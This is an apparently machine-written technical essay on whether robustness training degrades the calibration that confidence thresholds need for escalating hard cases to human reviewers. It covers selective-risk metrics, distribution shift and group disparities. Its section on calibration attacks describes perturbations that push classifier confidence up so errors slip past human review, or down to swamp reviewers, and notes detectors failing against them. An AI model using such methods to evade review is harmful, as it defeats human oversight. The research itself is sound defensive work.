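# Whether robustness training degrades the calibration needed for escalating to humans

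## How does a confidence threshold send hard cases to a human?

In selective prediction, a machine-learning model answers some cases and abstains on others. A common use is escalation, in which a person decides the cases the model abstains on. Online platforms moderate content this way. *Human-AI Teaming Through the Lens of Calibration* (Nalisnick, Qian and colleagues, 2026) describes models that catch obviously prohibited posts and pass the ambiguous ones to people, who can bring cultural context and common sense. Medical diagnosis is another standard example, in which a doctor takes over when the software is unsure. *Machine Learning with a Reject Option* (Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues, 2021) traces research on selective prediction back to 1970.

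Robustness training changes how a model learns so that small or unusual alterations to an input cause fewer errors. Escalation, however, depends on which errors remain and how confident the model is when it makes them. Sournac, Ben Jmaa and Braeckeveldt (2026), in *Robustness Meets Uncertainty*, warn that a model can become harder to fool while also becoming confident enough in its remaining mistakes that they pass the confidence check. Nobody reviews those mistakes, because the system treats them as ordinary confident answers.

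### Confidence, coverage and selective risk

A classifier that chooses among $K$ classes computes a raw score, or logit, $z_k$ for each class. The softmax function turns these scores into positive numbers that add up to one:

$$p_k = \frac{e^{z_k}}{\sum_{j=1}^{K} e^{z_j}}$$

The model's answer is the class with the highest value, and that highest value is its confidence, $\hat p$. Researchers have proposed many other scores, but Xia, Laurent and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Understanding Why Label Smoothing Degrades Selective Classification*, point out that the plain top probability is a popular default that performs reliably against the alternatives. (It suits one answer to one input. For agents that work through many steps, Lin, Lan and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents*, argue that a single number is too coarse.)

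The rule itself takes one line. Choose a threshold $\tau$, accept the model's answer if $\hat p \ge \tau$, and escalate otherwise. Two quantities describe what the rule does to a set of $N$ cases. Coverage is the share of cases that the model answers itself, and selective risk is the error rate among those answers:

$$\text{coverage} = \frac{\text{accepted answers}}{N}, \qquad \text{selective risk} = \frac{\text{accepted errors}}{\text{accepted answers}}$$

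An accepted error is a wrong answer whose confidence is above the threshold. Raising the threshold lowers coverage, and it also lowers selective risk if wrong answers tend to have lower confidence than right ones. In practice, an operator picks the threshold $\tau$ using labelled data held back from training. Xia and colleagues describe choosing the point on the risk-coverage curve that meets an outside requirement, such as at most 1% errors among accepted answers.

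Hendrickx and colleagues distinguish two reasons for a model to abstain. The input may be ambiguous, meaning it fits more than one class, or novel, meaning little or nothing in the training data resembles it. A threshold on softmax confidence uses one score to detect both. Softmax divides all the probability among the known classes whatever the input is, so a novel input will not necessarily get a low score.

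### Where the threshold should sit

Suppose that the model is right on a given case with probability $p$, that an accepted error costs $c_w$, and that a human review costs $c_r$. Suppose also, for now, that the reviewer is always right. Accepting the answer then costs $(1-p)\,c_w$ on average and escalating it costs $c_r$, so escalation is cheaper when

$$(1-p)\,c_w > c_r, \qquad \text{which is the same as} \qquad p < 1 - \frac{c_r}{c_w}$$

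With an error cost of 100 and a review cost of 5, the threshold is $1 - 5/100 = 0.95$. A case with $p = 0.90$ has an expected error cost of 10, so a review costing 5 is worthwhile. At $p = 0.99$ the expected error cost is 1, so a review would cost more than it saves. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju (2026) prove in *Act or Escalate?* that this threshold is the only one that minimises expected cost when the model's confidence equals its true chance of being right. They had language-model agents in mind, but the proof applies to any model with a score. The rule goes back to C. K. Chow, who formulated the cost-based version in 1970.

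Chow's rule depends only on which side of the threshold a case falls. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) illustrates this with a review that costs a fifth as much as an error. The threshold is then 0.8, and the decision is the same whether the true probability is 0.88 or 0.96. A model can therefore estimate probabilities quite poorly far from the threshold and still escalate the right cases.

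The cost of an error is often harder to estimate than the cost of a review, which *LLM Performance Predictors* (2026), a study of content moderation, calculates as the reviewers' total time multiplied by their hourly rate. An operator who cannot estimate the cost of an error can instead set a maximum selective risk and seek the highest coverage, or fix the coverage and seek the lowest selective risk. Fixing the coverage suits a review team that can read only a limited number of cases a day. Franc, Prusa and Voracek (2021), in *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers*, prove that all three approaches lead to the same strategy, which is to rank cases by expected error and send those above a cutoff to a reviewer. The approaches differ only in where they place the cutoff.

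The proofs assume that the true probabilities are known, but a real model only estimates them. *Multiple Reject Thresholds for Improving Classification Reliability* (2000) shows that Chow's rule is no longer optimal when those estimates contain errors, and proposes a separate threshold for each class. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju show that if a model overstates its chance of being right by a constant amount $\mu$, a nominal threshold of $\tau$ works like a threshold of $\tau - \mu$. In the example above, a model that overstates by five percentage points accepts every case whose true probability is 0.90 or more. A case at 0.90 has an expected error cost of 10, twice the cost of the review it should have had.

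The assumption of a perfect reviewer can go as well. Lonkar (2026), in *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition*, gives the rule for a reviewer who errs at a rate $r_H$. A review now costs $c_r + r_H\,c_w$, and the threshold drops to

$$1 - r_H - \frac{c_r}{c_w}$$

If the reviewer gets 2% of cases wrong, the threshold drops from 0.95 to 0.93. This still assumes the same error rate for every case, which is optimistic because the escalated cases are selected for being difficult. Nalisnick and colleagues let the error rate vary from case to case. When reviews are free and all errors are equally bad, the best policy is to defer whenever the human is more likely than the model to be right on that case. Often the human has the better chance because of information the model never received, such as what they know about a patient after years of acquaintance.

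### Two ways of training for robustness

Ordinary training adjusts a model's parameters $\theta$ to make the average loss on the training examples small. The loss is a number that grows as the model puts less probability on the correct label. Adversarial training replaces each example by the worst version of it that an attacker could produce within fixed limits:

$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)} \left[ \max_{\|\delta\| \le \varepsilon} \ell\big(f_\theta(x+\delta),\, y\big) \right]$$

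Here $x$ is the input, $y$ its correct label, $\delta$ the alteration and $\varepsilon$ the perturbation budget. For images, the budget usually limits how much any single pixel may change, and it is small enough that a person would hardly notice. Nobody can solve the inner maximisation exactly for a neural network, so developers approximate it, most often with projected gradient descent. This procedure starts from a random point inside the budget, takes a small step in the direction that raises the loss fastest, and moves the point back to the edge if it has left the permitted region. It repeats this process several times. The developers then update the model on the altered input with its original label, and the search begins again against the updated model. Sournac and colleagues observe that this objective targets correct labels throughout the permitted region but does not explicitly require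 low confidence on the remaining errors. The loss does penalise confident wrong answers more heavily than hesitant ones during training, so the effect on confidence for new inputs is not obvious in advance.

Data augmentation is simpler than adversarial training and takes less computation, because it involves no search for a worst case. Developers train the model on randomly transformed copies of the examples. Some transformations leave the label unchanged, such as cropping an image, flipping it, shifting its colours, blanking out a square (Cutout) or blending several distorted versions of the same picture (AugMix). Others change the label too. MixUp overlays two training images and mixes their labels in the same proportion, so the target might be 70% cat and 30% dog. CutMix pastes a patch of one image into another and mixes the labels in a similar way. A model trained on mixed labels learns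 from targets that are uncertain between classes, which complicates the study of its confidence. Xia and colleagues therefore left MixUp and CutMix out of their experiments and used only transformations such as crops, flips and colour changes. Augmentation can also be combined with adversarial training. Sournac and colleagues ran each of their adversarial training methods with four augmentation schemes.

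### Three properties behind one word

People who call a model "well calibrated" may mean that its confidence matches its accuracy, that its wrong answers have lower confidence than its right ones, or that a threshold chosen last month still works as it did then. A model can have any one of these properties without the others, and robustness training could damage each separately.

Calibration in the strict sense is agreement between confidence and accuracy. Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, give the usual illustration: of 100 predictions made with confidence 0.8, 80 should be correct. Perfect calibration requires the same agreement at every level of confidence. The standard measure is the expected calibration error (ECE). It sorts the $n$ predictions into $M$ bins by confidence, takes the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each bin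 $B_m$, and averages the gaps with weights according to the number of predictions in the bin:

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{|B_m|}{n}\,\Big|\,\text{acc}(B_m) - \text{conf}(B_m)\,\Big|$$

A model can have a low ECE and still fail to escalate cases that it should, because ECE averages over the whole range of confidence, while escalation depends on calibration near the threshold. In an invented set of 1,000 predictions, a model gives 600 a confidence of 0.95, and 90% of those are right. It gives the other 400 a confidence of 0.70, and 70% of those are right. The ECE is $0.6 \times 0.05 + 0.4 \times 0 = 0.03$, which most researchers would find respectable. With the costs used earlier, the threshold of 0.95 accepts all 600 of the overrated answers, each with an expected error cost of 10, when a review would have cost 5.

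Guo and colleagues brought calibration to wide attention by comparing an old five-layer network with a 110-layer one on CIFAR-100, a benchmark of small photographs in 100 classes. The old network's average confidence was close to its accuracy. The deep network was more accurate, but its average confidence was well above its accuracy. They linked the change to greater model capacity, because a large network that already classifies nearly all its training examples correctly can still lower its loss by becoming more confident about them. Not all later designs have followed this pattern. *VOLTA* (2026) cites evidence that two newer families of image model, MLP-Mixer and the Vision Transformer, are highly accurate and well calibrated.

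Even a perfectly calibrated model can be useless for escalation. Suppose a model is right on 90% of cases and reports a confidence of 0.90 on every one. Its ECE is zero, but a threshold of 0.95 would escalate every case and a threshold of 0.85 would escalate none. Nalisnick and colleagues call the weakest form of calibration marginal, meaning that the predictor treats all inputs as one group and gives each the group's average. *Experts Don't Cheat* (2024) points out more generally that a model can ignore parts of its input and remain well calibrated, because calibration constrains only the averages over the groups the model distinguishes.

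This model lacks error ranking. Error ranking means giving wrong answers lower confidence than right ones, whatever the absolute numbers. The common measure is the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC), applied to detecting errors. It is the probability that a randomly drawn right answer has higher confidence than a randomly drawn wrong one, with ties counting as half. Perfect ranking gives an AUROC of 1, while the model with constant confidence gets 0.5, the same as random ranking.

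Poor calibration can leave the ranking of cases intact. Xia and colleagues give an extreme example in which they raise the top probability to the power of 1,000. A confidence of 0.999 becomes about 0.37, and 0.99 becomes about 0.00004. These values are far too low for answers that are nearly always right. But the order of the cases stays the same, so an operator who changed the threshold by the same formula would escalate the same cases.

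A calibration repair that only stretches or squeezes the confidence scale cannot improve the ranking of cases. Rabanser and Papernot (2025), in *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?*, examined the most widely used repair, temperature scaling, which divides all the logits by a single number before the softmax. In their experiments on CIFAR-100, it improved ECE for all three networks they tried but left the quality of selective prediction largely unchanged. Averaging five separately trained networks improved selective prediction because averaging can reorder the cases. Temperature scaling can also reorder cases when there are more than two classes. Suppose one input has two classes with logits of 2 and 1.9 and all others far below, while another has one class at 2 and nine at 0. The first input starts with the higher confidence, 0.52 against 0.45. After all the logits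 are divided by 0.5, the second has the higher confidence, 0.86 against 0.55. Rabanser and Papernot describe the gains from such reordering as real but limited.

The remaining property is whether a threshold chosen earlier keeps its meaning. Anything that shifts the confidence scores changes which answers a cut-off of 0.95 selects. *Recalibrating a Typed-Decision Model in an Afternoon* (2026) shows this on a small, practical problem in which the model's decisions fall into several groups, each with confidence distorted in its own way. Refitting the scores within each group preserves their order in that group, but a single cut-off on the new scale corresponds to a different cut-off on the old scale for each group. With a wrong accepted answer counted as a loss of 1, answering everything gave an average loss of 0.306 per item. Refitting the scores and using one cut-off reduced the loss by up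 to 0.028 per item compared with a single cut-off on the old scores. Keeping the old scores and using a separate cut-off for each group gave the same reduction to within 0.001.

If robustness training changes the scale of a model's confidence scores but preserves how they rank cases, an operator with fresh labelled data can choose a new threshold in an afternoon. The harm is then limited to operators who reuse the old threshold without checking it. If the ranking has deteriorated, the damage is more serious because no choice of threshold can restore it.

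### Summing up over all thresholds

Comparing models at one threshold can mislead, since one model may look better at 90% coverage and worse at 60%. Researchers therefore often report an average over all thresholds. The most common is the area under the risk-coverage curve (AURC), where the curve plots selective risk against coverage and a lower area is better. Franc and colleagues interpret AURC as the expected selective risk if the target coverage were picked at random.

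Traub, Bungert and colleagues (2024), in *Overcoming Common Flaws in the Evaluation of Selective Classification Systems*, object that AURC gives far too much weight to the few most confident errors. Selective risk divides the number of errors by the number of accepted answers, so at very low coverage, when few answers are accepted, a single error makes it very large. With 20 predictions ranked by confidence, an error in first place adds 0.18 to the AURC, 72 times the 0.0025 added by an error in last place. On CIFAR-10, a ten-class relative of CIFAR-100, Traub and colleagues found that one scoring method got a better AURC than a competitor with both higher accuracy and better error ranking. The competitor's AURC was worse because of its most confident mistakes, which were on images that turned out to be highly ambiguous or wrongly labelled.

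Their alternative starts from the generalised risk, which divides accepted errors by all $N$ cases instead of by the accepted ones. Averaged over coverage, it gives the area under the generalised risk-coverage curve, AUGRC. In the list of 20, an error in first place now adds 0.05 and an error in last place 0.0025, so the weight falls evenly with rank. AUGRC lies between 0 and 0.5, lower is better, and it depends on just two quantities, accuracy ($acc$) and the AUROC for error detection:

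$$\text{AUGRC} = (1-\text{AUROC})\cdot acc\,(1-acc) + \tfrac{1}{2}(1-acc)^2$$

The term on the right is what would remain with perfect ranking, and the term on the left is what ranking errors badly adds. For a score that carries no information, the two terms add up to half the error rate. When Traub and colleagues replaced AURC with AUGRC, the top three of 13 scoring methods changed on five of six datasets.

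Because the formula also includes accuracy, AUGRC is not a pure test of whether a model flags its own errors. A model with 90% accuracy and an AUROC of 0.90 has an AUGRC of 0.014. A second model with 94% accuracy reaches the same AUGRC with an AUROC of only about 0.78, because its higher accuracy offsets much worse ranking. So an unchanged AUGRC after robustness training does not prove that the ranking survived. But if accuracy rises and AUGRC gets worse on the same inputs, the ranking must have deteriorated.

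### A more robust model that lets more errors through

An invented example shows how a model can be more accurate but worse at escalating. Model A, which had ordinary training, and model B, which had robustness training, process the same 1,000 altered inputs. The reviewer is always right. Each accepted error counts as a loss of 100, and each review counts as a loss of 5.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
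| Errors before any review | 100 | 60 |
| Cases escalated | 200 | 150 |
| Errors among the escalated cases | 80 | 30 |
| Answers accepted | 800 | 850 |
| Accepted errors | 20 | 30 |
| Selective risk | 2.5% | 3.5% |
| Total cost with escalation | 3,000 | 3,750 |
| Total cost with no escalation | 10,000 | 6,000 |

B makes 40% fewer errors, so it is better by the usual test of robustness and would be the better choice for a system with no human in it. Once a person reviews the doubtful cases, A has fewer accepted errors and a lower total cost, because its threshold sends 80% of its errors to review and B's sends only half. B's lighter review workload is also a doubtful benefit. Its reviewers read 50 fewer cases, but only one in five contains an error, compared with two in five for A's reviewers.

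Raising B's threshold until it also escalates 200 cases would match A's cost only if the extra 50 cases contained 10 errors, a rate of 20%. That is as high as the error rate among the 150 cases B was least confident about, and if B's confidence ranks cases usefully, the rate should normally fall as confidence rises. If the extra cases were no more error-prone than B's accepted answers overall, they would contain about two errors, and reviewing them would cost more than it saved.

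## Does a threshold keep working when inputs change or are attacked?

An operator chooses a threshold using past labelled cases and then applies it to new ones. The new cases may differ from the old ones, for example because a hospital replaces its scanner, a camera lens gets dirty, or a platform's users pick up new slang. Researchers call this distribution shift, a difference between the inputs a model receives in use and those its developers trained and tested it on.

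A shift in the inputs usually lowers accuracy, and its effect on escalation depends on whether confidence falls too. If it does, more cases drop below the threshold and go to reviewers. The accepted answers can stay about as reliable as before, and the longer queue shows the operator that something has changed. If confidence stays high, the queue looks normal even though more of the accepted answers are wrong.

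Robustness training is one response to the accuracy models lose when inputs change or are attacked. Judging its effect on confidence requires comparing models trained this way with models that weren't, under the same conditions.

### Calibration gets worse as the shift grows

In *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?*, Ovadia, Nado and colleagues (2019) ran the first large comparison of confidence scores under shift. They trained image classifiers on CIFAR-10 and on ImageNet, a benchmark of photographs in 1,000 classes, using only random flips and crops as augmentation. They then tested the classifiers on each test set under 16 kinds of distortion, such as blur, each at five intensities. They also trained a model to predict clicks on online advertisements in the Criteo dataset, and simulated shift by replacing a growing share of the category entries with random ones.

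Accuracy and calibration both got worse as the shift grew, whichever method produced the confidence scores. The table gives the median and upper-quartile expected calibration error (ECE) across the altered test sets for three of the methods.

| ECE on altered inputs | Single network | With temperature scaling | Average of ten networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, median | 0.127 | 0.049 | 0.037 |
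| CIFAR-10, upper quartile | 0.288 | 0.180 | 0.110 |
| ImageNet, median | 0.102 | 0.072 | 0.032 |
| ImageNet, upper quartile | 0.164 | 0.129 | 0.053 |
| Criteo, median | 0.097 | 0.113 | 0.100 |
| Criteo, upper quartile | 0.135 | 0.149 | 0.141 |

Temperature scaling worked well on clean test data but much less well on altered data, because it has only one number to adjust. Developers choose the temperature so that confidence matches accuracy on clean examples. The same temperature then divides the logits of a badly blurred image, about which the network is far more overconfident. The correction removed only some of the overconfidence on the image benchmarks, and it made calibration worse on the advertising data.

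Averaging the predictions of ten separately trained networks worked best on images, and five networks gave most of the benefit. Doubling the width of a single network did not help under medium or strong distortion, so the gain does not come from size alone. More plausibly, networks trained from different random starting points disagree about unfamiliar inputs, which lowers the top probability in the averaged prediction.

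But averaging has limits. Ovadia and colleagues also trained models to recognise ten classes of bacteria from DNA sequences, then tested them on data that included sequences from 60 classes absent from training. Among the answers that a confidence threshold of 0.9 would have accepted, the best method was right less than 65% of the time.

### Newer models start from a better position

The networks in that comparison are old, and more recent ones often begin with better calibration. Many developers now fine-tune a foundation model, a large network already trained on broad data, for their own task. *Where are we with calibration under dataset shift in image classification?* (2025) reports that these fine-tuned models are substantially better calibrated under shift than networks trained from scratch, whichever correction developers apply afterwards. Corrections still helped, including temperature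 scaling when the fitting data contained some images from outside the task's classes, so that the temperature reflected at least some unfamiliar inputs.

Corrections fitted only to clean data remain unreliable when inputs shift. *Beyond Overconfidence* (2025) found that they improved newer image models on clean inputs and under mild distortion, but the benefit shrank quickly as the shift grew more severe. On ImageNet-A, a set of photographs chosen to be hard for classifiers, corrected models could have a higher ECE than uncorrected ones. This can happen when a model is underconfident on clean data. The correction raises its confidence to match its clean accuracy, so the model becomes overconfident when accuracy drops. The corrected newer models still had a lower ECE than corrected older ones, even under severe shift.

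Temperature scaling fitted on clean data can achieve little when inputs change. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026), which covers foundation models for geospatial data, reports that one model's ECE on satellite images under heavy cloud was 0.400 before temperature scaling and 0.403 after it. Combining several classifiers helped only partly. Using a final layer based on Gaussian processes roughly halved the overconfidence under heavy cloud at similar accuracy. The 2019 result on temperature scaling has therefore held up, though the amount of overconfidence to correct now depends more on the choice of model.

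### How much the model must hand over

Moving the threshold can make up for poor calibration only if the model's confidence still ranks errors below correct predictions after the inputs change. In *How to Fix a Broken Confidence Estimator*, Cattelan and Silva (2023) tested this ranking on 84 publicly available ImageNet classifiers, using a normalised AURC that is 0 for a perfect ranking and 1 for a random one.

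Every model ranked its errors worse on ImageNetV2 than on the original test set. ImageNetV2 is a newer set of photographs that other researchers collected by the same procedure. The decline in ranking closely followed the drop in accuracy. Among the 84 classifiers, less accurate ones already tended to rank their errors worse on the original images, and accurate classifiers fitted the same pattern when they faced harder images. Six of the classifiers also fitted this pattern on distorted images. Cattelan and Silva conclude that the loss of accuracy accounts for the apparent loss of robustness in the ranking.

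So if robustness training raises accuracy on altered inputs, the ranking on those inputs should improve too. If it doesn't, the training has probably done some harm. However, the pattern was this clear only after Cattelan and Silva rescored the classifiers by normalising their logits, which they did because the plain confidence of some very accurate models ranked errors badly. One such model, EfficientNet-V2-XL, could not reach a 2% error rate at any coverage with its plain confidence, but reached it at 55.3% coverage after rescoring.

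They also calculated how much a standard network, ResNet-50, would have to escalate to keep its original accuracy of 80.84%. For three ways of computing the score, the table gives the highest coverage at which the accepted answers are still that accurate.

| Test images | Accuracy at full coverage | Coverage, plain confidence | Coverage, temperature tuned for ranking | Coverage, normalised logits |
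|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original ImageNet | 80.84% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| ImageNetV2 | 69.77% | 76.24% | 76.22% | 78.66% |
| Distorted, level 2 of 5 | 58.90% | 52.31% | 55.87% | 58.58% |

As distortion increases, accuracy falls to 49.77% at level 3, 37.92% at level 4 and 26.51% at level 5. Cattelan and Silva report coverage of 40.89% at level 3 and 24.65% at level 4.

Of 1,000 images distorted at level 2, the network gets about 411 wrong. Using plain confidence, it would pass 477 to people, and about 311 of those would be errors, so nearly two thirds of the reviews would be worthwhile. About 100 errors would remain among the 523 accepted answers. Escalation can therefore restore the old accuracy, but only with a review team large enough to handle almost half the cases.

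These coverages show what the ranking allows if someone picks the right threshold for each test set, which requires labels for the distorted images. An operator without those labels would keep the old threshold. In this exercise, the old threshold accepted every image, so at level 2 the operator would still have accepted every image, with 59% accuracy.

### The distance from an ideal ranking

Rabanser and Papernot offer a way to see how much room for improvement remains. Imagine a model with overall accuracy $a$ whose confidence places every right answer above every wrong one. At coverage $c$ its accepted answers would have accuracy

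$$\overline{\text{acc}}(c) = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } c \le a \\ a/c & \text{if } c > a \end{cases}$$

An ideal ranking puts every correct answer ahead of every wrong one, so the model accepts only correct answers until coverage exceeds the share it gets right. Every further answer it accepts is wrong. At distortion level 2, ResNet-50 answers 58.9% of inputs correctly ($a = 0.589$), so an ideal ranking would give 100% accuracy at its coverage of 52.31%. Its accuracy at that coverage is 80.84%, about 19 percentage points lower.

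Rabanser and Papernot prove an upper limit on this gap and split it into five parts:

$$\text{gap}(c) \;\le\; \varepsilon_{\text{Bayes}} + \varepsilon_{\text{approx}} + \varepsilon_{\text{rank}} + \varepsilon_{\text{stat}} + \varepsilon_{\text{misc}}$$

The first term, $\varepsilon_{\text{Bayes}}$, covers inputs so ambiguous that nobody could predict the label with certainty. The term $\varepsilon_{\text{approx}}$ measures how far the model falls short of the best possible predictor on the cases it accepts, and $\varepsilon_{\text{rank}}$ is the accuracy lost by accepting the wrong cases. The term $\varepsilon_{\text{stat}}$ reflects the limited number of test cases and halves when that number quadruples. The last term covers practical imperfections, mainly incomplete training and distribution shift.

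The gap widened as Rabanser and Papernot applied stronger distortions to CIFAR-10. They also found a gap from shift on Camelyon17, a dataset of tissue images for cancer detection whose test images come from a different hospital system than the training images. To reduce the gap from shift, they recommend adapting the model to the new inputs or giving more weight to training examples that resemble them.

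The formula is more useful for listing causes than for measuring how much each one contributes, because it is an inequality and one change can affect several terms. A larger network, for example, can improve both its predictions and its ranking of them. Robustness training probably affects several terms too. It is meant to reduce the damage from altered inputs, but it also changes the predictions and the scores that rank them.

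### Unfamiliar classes among the most confident answers

A blurred or noisy input still belongs to one of the classes the model knows. In practice, some inputs belong to none of them, so any label the model gives them is wrong. Liang, Peng and Sun (2024) argue in *Selective Classification Under Distribution Shifts* that researchers should test a threshold on ordinary inputs, altered inputs and inputs from unknown classes together, because an operator faces all three.

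EVA, a model with 88.76% accuracy on ImageNet, was wrong more often on its most confident answers, the ones a strict threshold would accept, when the test images changed. With ordinary softmax confidence, its selective risk (the error rate among accepted answers) was 3.2% on the standard test set, averaged over coverages up to 10%. Adding distorted images to that set raised it to 4.5%, and adding photographs of unknown classes instead raised it to 13.1%. With the unknown classes, raising the threshold eventually increased selective risk, which at very low coverage was almost as high as with no threshold.

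Liang and colleagues got far better results from the same network by replacing the softmax value with the margin, which is the highest logit minus the second-highest. Selective risk over the same coverages was 0.16% on the standard images, 0.24% with distorted images added and 1.04% with unknown classes added. Both scores were computed on the same images and labels, so Traub and colleagues' objection to AURC, that a few mislabelled images can dominate the result, does not explain the difference. The scores differ in that softmax confidence depends on all 1,000 logits and the margin on only two. Dividing the logits by a smaller and smaller temperature makes the softmax ranking approach the margin ranking.

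The advantage did not carry over to every task. The two scores performed about equally when Liang and colleagues tested a model for wildlife photographs from new camera locations and another for product reviews by new customers. With softmax confidence, selective risk among the most confident answers rose from 1.14% to 1.88% when they added the new customers' reviews, and it barely changed on the wildlife photographs. The severe failure therefore depends on the combination of model and input, and an operator has to test for it. Liang and colleagues measured whole risk-coverage curves and left open how to choose the threshold.

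### One threshold for unequal groups

A threshold can also fail for some groups even when average performance looks good. In *Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups*, Jones, Sagawa and colleagues (2020) studied five datasets in which a misleading clue usually goes with the right answer. In one, the task is to detect fluid around the lungs in chest X-rays. Doctors often treat this condition with a chest tube, so a model can learn to look for the tube. It then tends to miss untreated patients, who have the fluid but no tube.

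On all five datasets, average accuracy rose as the models abstained more, but the group with the lowest initial accuracy often gained little or nothing. On MultiNLI, where models judge whether one sentence follows from another, lowering coverage from 100% to 50% raised that group's accuracy from 65% to 75%, while the next-worst group went from 77% to 95%. On CelebA, where models identified hair colour in photographs of celebrities, the worst group's accuracy fell as the threshold rose, because the model was more likely to be wrong about that group when it was more confident.

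The explanation lies in how each group's confidence is distributed. Jones and colleagues give every answer a signed score, positive if it is right and negative if it is wrong, with a size that grows with confidence. For two classes they use

$$\pm\tfrac{1}{2}\log\frac{\hat p}{1-\hat p}$$

so that a confidence of 0.50 becomes 0 and a confidence of 0.88 becomes about 1. A threshold removes the middle of this distribution and keeps both ends. Suppose that a group's signed scores follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, centred at 0.5. With no threshold, 69% of its answers are right. With a threshold of 1 on this scale, 82% of the accepted answers are right. If another group's curve is centred at −0.5, the same threshold lowers accuracy from 31% to 18%, because more of the wrong side survives the cut.

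Jones and colleagues prove that, for a broad family of symmetric distributions, a group's accuracy rises with the threshold if it starts at 50% or above and falls if it starts below. Real distributions are often lopsided, and on three of the datasets the worst group's accuracy both rose and fell as the threshold increased. They also compared each model with a hypothetical one that accepts the same numbers of right and wrong answers but spreads them over the groups at random. The real models did worse than the hypothetical ones on the worst group, so the threshold was adding to an existing disparity.

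Differences in accuracy between groups also make a threshold unreliable when the mix of cases changes. Suppose accepted answers are 75% accurate in one group and 95% accurate in another. If the first group supplies 5% of the accepted answers, the overall selective risk is 6%. If its share grows to 30%, the risk rises to 11%, even though the model, the threshold and each group's accuracy are unchanged.

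As a partial remedy, Jones and colleagues trained models to minimise the loss on whichever group was doing worst. The groups then had more similar accuracy before any abstention, and raising the threshold improved the worst group's accuracy on every dataset. The method needs group labels during training, which are not always available, but the result shows that one kind of robustness training can make abstention work better.

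### Attacks that change the confidence and leave the answer alone

An attacker can also alter inputs on purpose, and may target the model's confidence instead of its answer. Obadinma, Zhu and Guo (2024), in *Calibration Attacks*, studied small alterations to images that change a model's confidence without changing its chosen class. Accuracy stays the same, so an operator who monitors only accuracy would not notice the attack.

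Before any attack, a ResNet-50 tested on CIFAR-100 was 88.1% accurate, with an average confidence of 0.916 and an ECE of 0.052. An attack designed to lower confidence reduced the average to 0.465 and raised ECE to 0.540. In a system that escalates low-confidence cases, this attack would overwhelm reviewers with cases the model had answered correctly. An attack designed to raise confidence increased the average to 0.996 but ECE only to 0.124, because the model was usually right and its confidence was already high.

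The second attack looks mild when measured by ECE, but it may be the more dangerous one for escalation. With an average confidence of 0.996, fewer than one answer in ten can fall below a threshold of 0.95. About 12% of the answers are wrong, so some errors must be accepted without review, and most will be if many of the answers below the threshold are correct. Obadinma and colleagues did not measure accepted errors or reviewers' workload, so the exact damage is unknown. They found that lowering confidence by ten percentage points took fewer attempts than raising it by the same amount, which suggests that overloading reviewers is easier than getting errors past them.

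The most damaging attack lowers confidence in right answers and raises it in wrong ones. It raised ECE to 0.606 on CIFAR-100 and from 0.019 to 0.419 on a benchmark of German traffic signs. The attack disrupts the ranking of answers by confidence, so changing the threshold would not repair the damage. Unlike simpler attacks, it requires the attacker to know which answers are wrong.

Existing detectors were not a reliable safeguard. One detector perfectly separated ordinary adversarial images from clean ones on CIFAR-100, but it did little better than chance against the attack that raised confidence, with an AUROC of 0.52.

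Adversarially trained networks usually held up better. The next table compares ordinary and adversarially trained versions of ResNet-50 under the most damaging attack. Caltech-101 is a benchmark of object photographs.

| ECE before and after the attack | Ordinary training | Adversarial training |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 | 0.052 → 0.606 | 0.035 → 0.431 |
| Caltech-101 | 0.035 → 0.397 | 0.038 → 0.079 |
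| Traffic signs | 0.019 → 0.419 | 0.017 → 0.160 |

The protection was strong on Caltech-101 and weak on CIFAR-100, where adversarial training also lowered accuracy from 88.1% to 79.0%. Obadinma and colleagues tried training on confidence attacks specifically, and this protected ResNet-50 less than standard adversarial training did on all three benchmarks. Their most effective defence overall was a rescaling that moves low confidence values upwards, on the assumption that an accurate model should usually be confident. It brought ECE after the attack down to 0.218 on CIFAR-100. For escalation that is a doubtful gain, because the rescaling works only from the altered confidence and has no means of telling which low scores belong to errors. (Other researchers have worked on guaranteed limits to the calibration error an attack can cause, and on attacks against the confidence that language models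 state in words.)

Obadinma and colleagues also tested three models from RobustBench, a public ranking of adversarially robust classifiers. On CIFAR-100, these models had an ECE between 0.137 and 0.190 before the attack, compared with 0.035 for the adversarially trained ResNet-50. The attack raised their ECE comparatively little, to between 0.209 and 0.248, but Obadinma and colleagues judge them unsuitable where calibration matters. The models also differ from ResNet-50 in architecture and are less accurate, so we can't tell from this comparison whether adversarial training caused their poor calibration.

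## Why would robustness training change a model's confidence?

Adversarial training changes the examples a model learns from, so it also changes the probabilities that fit those examples best. This effect is easier to see in a case small enough to solve exactly, because comparisons of trained networks mix it with differences in architecture and accuracy.

### A case with one input

As an illustration, take two equally common classes, +1 and −1, and a single input number $x$. Inputs from class +1 follow a bell curve with mean +1 and variance 1, and inputs from class −1 follow the same curve with mean −1. Bayes' rule gives the correct log-odds of class +1, meaning the logarithm of its probability divided by the probability of class −1:

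$$\log\frac{P(+1 \mid x)}{P(-1 \mid x)} = \frac{(x+1)^2-(x-1)^2}{2} = 2x$$

A logistic model computes a score $wx$ and reports $1/(1+e^{-wx})$ as the probability of class +1. With enough data, ordinary training finds $w = 2$, so the model's confidence is correct everywhere.

In adversarial training, an attacker may shift each input by up to $\varepsilon$. The most damaging shift uses the whole budget and moves the input towards the other class. With $y$ as the correct label and $w$ positive, the worst-case loss is

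$$\log\left(1+e^{-w(yx-\varepsilon)}\right)$$

The quantity $yx-\varepsilon$ follows a bell curve with mean $1-\varepsilon$. The model therefore learns what it would have learned from unaltered classes with means $\pm(1-\varepsilon)$, and its log-odds are $2(1-\varepsilon)x$, or $x$ when $\varepsilon = 0.5$. Dobriban, Hassani and colleagues (2022) derive the general version of this reduction, for linear models and any decreasing loss, in *Provable tradeoffs in adversarially robust classification*. *Asymptotic Behavior of Adversarial Training in Binary Classification* (2020) uses the same reduction.

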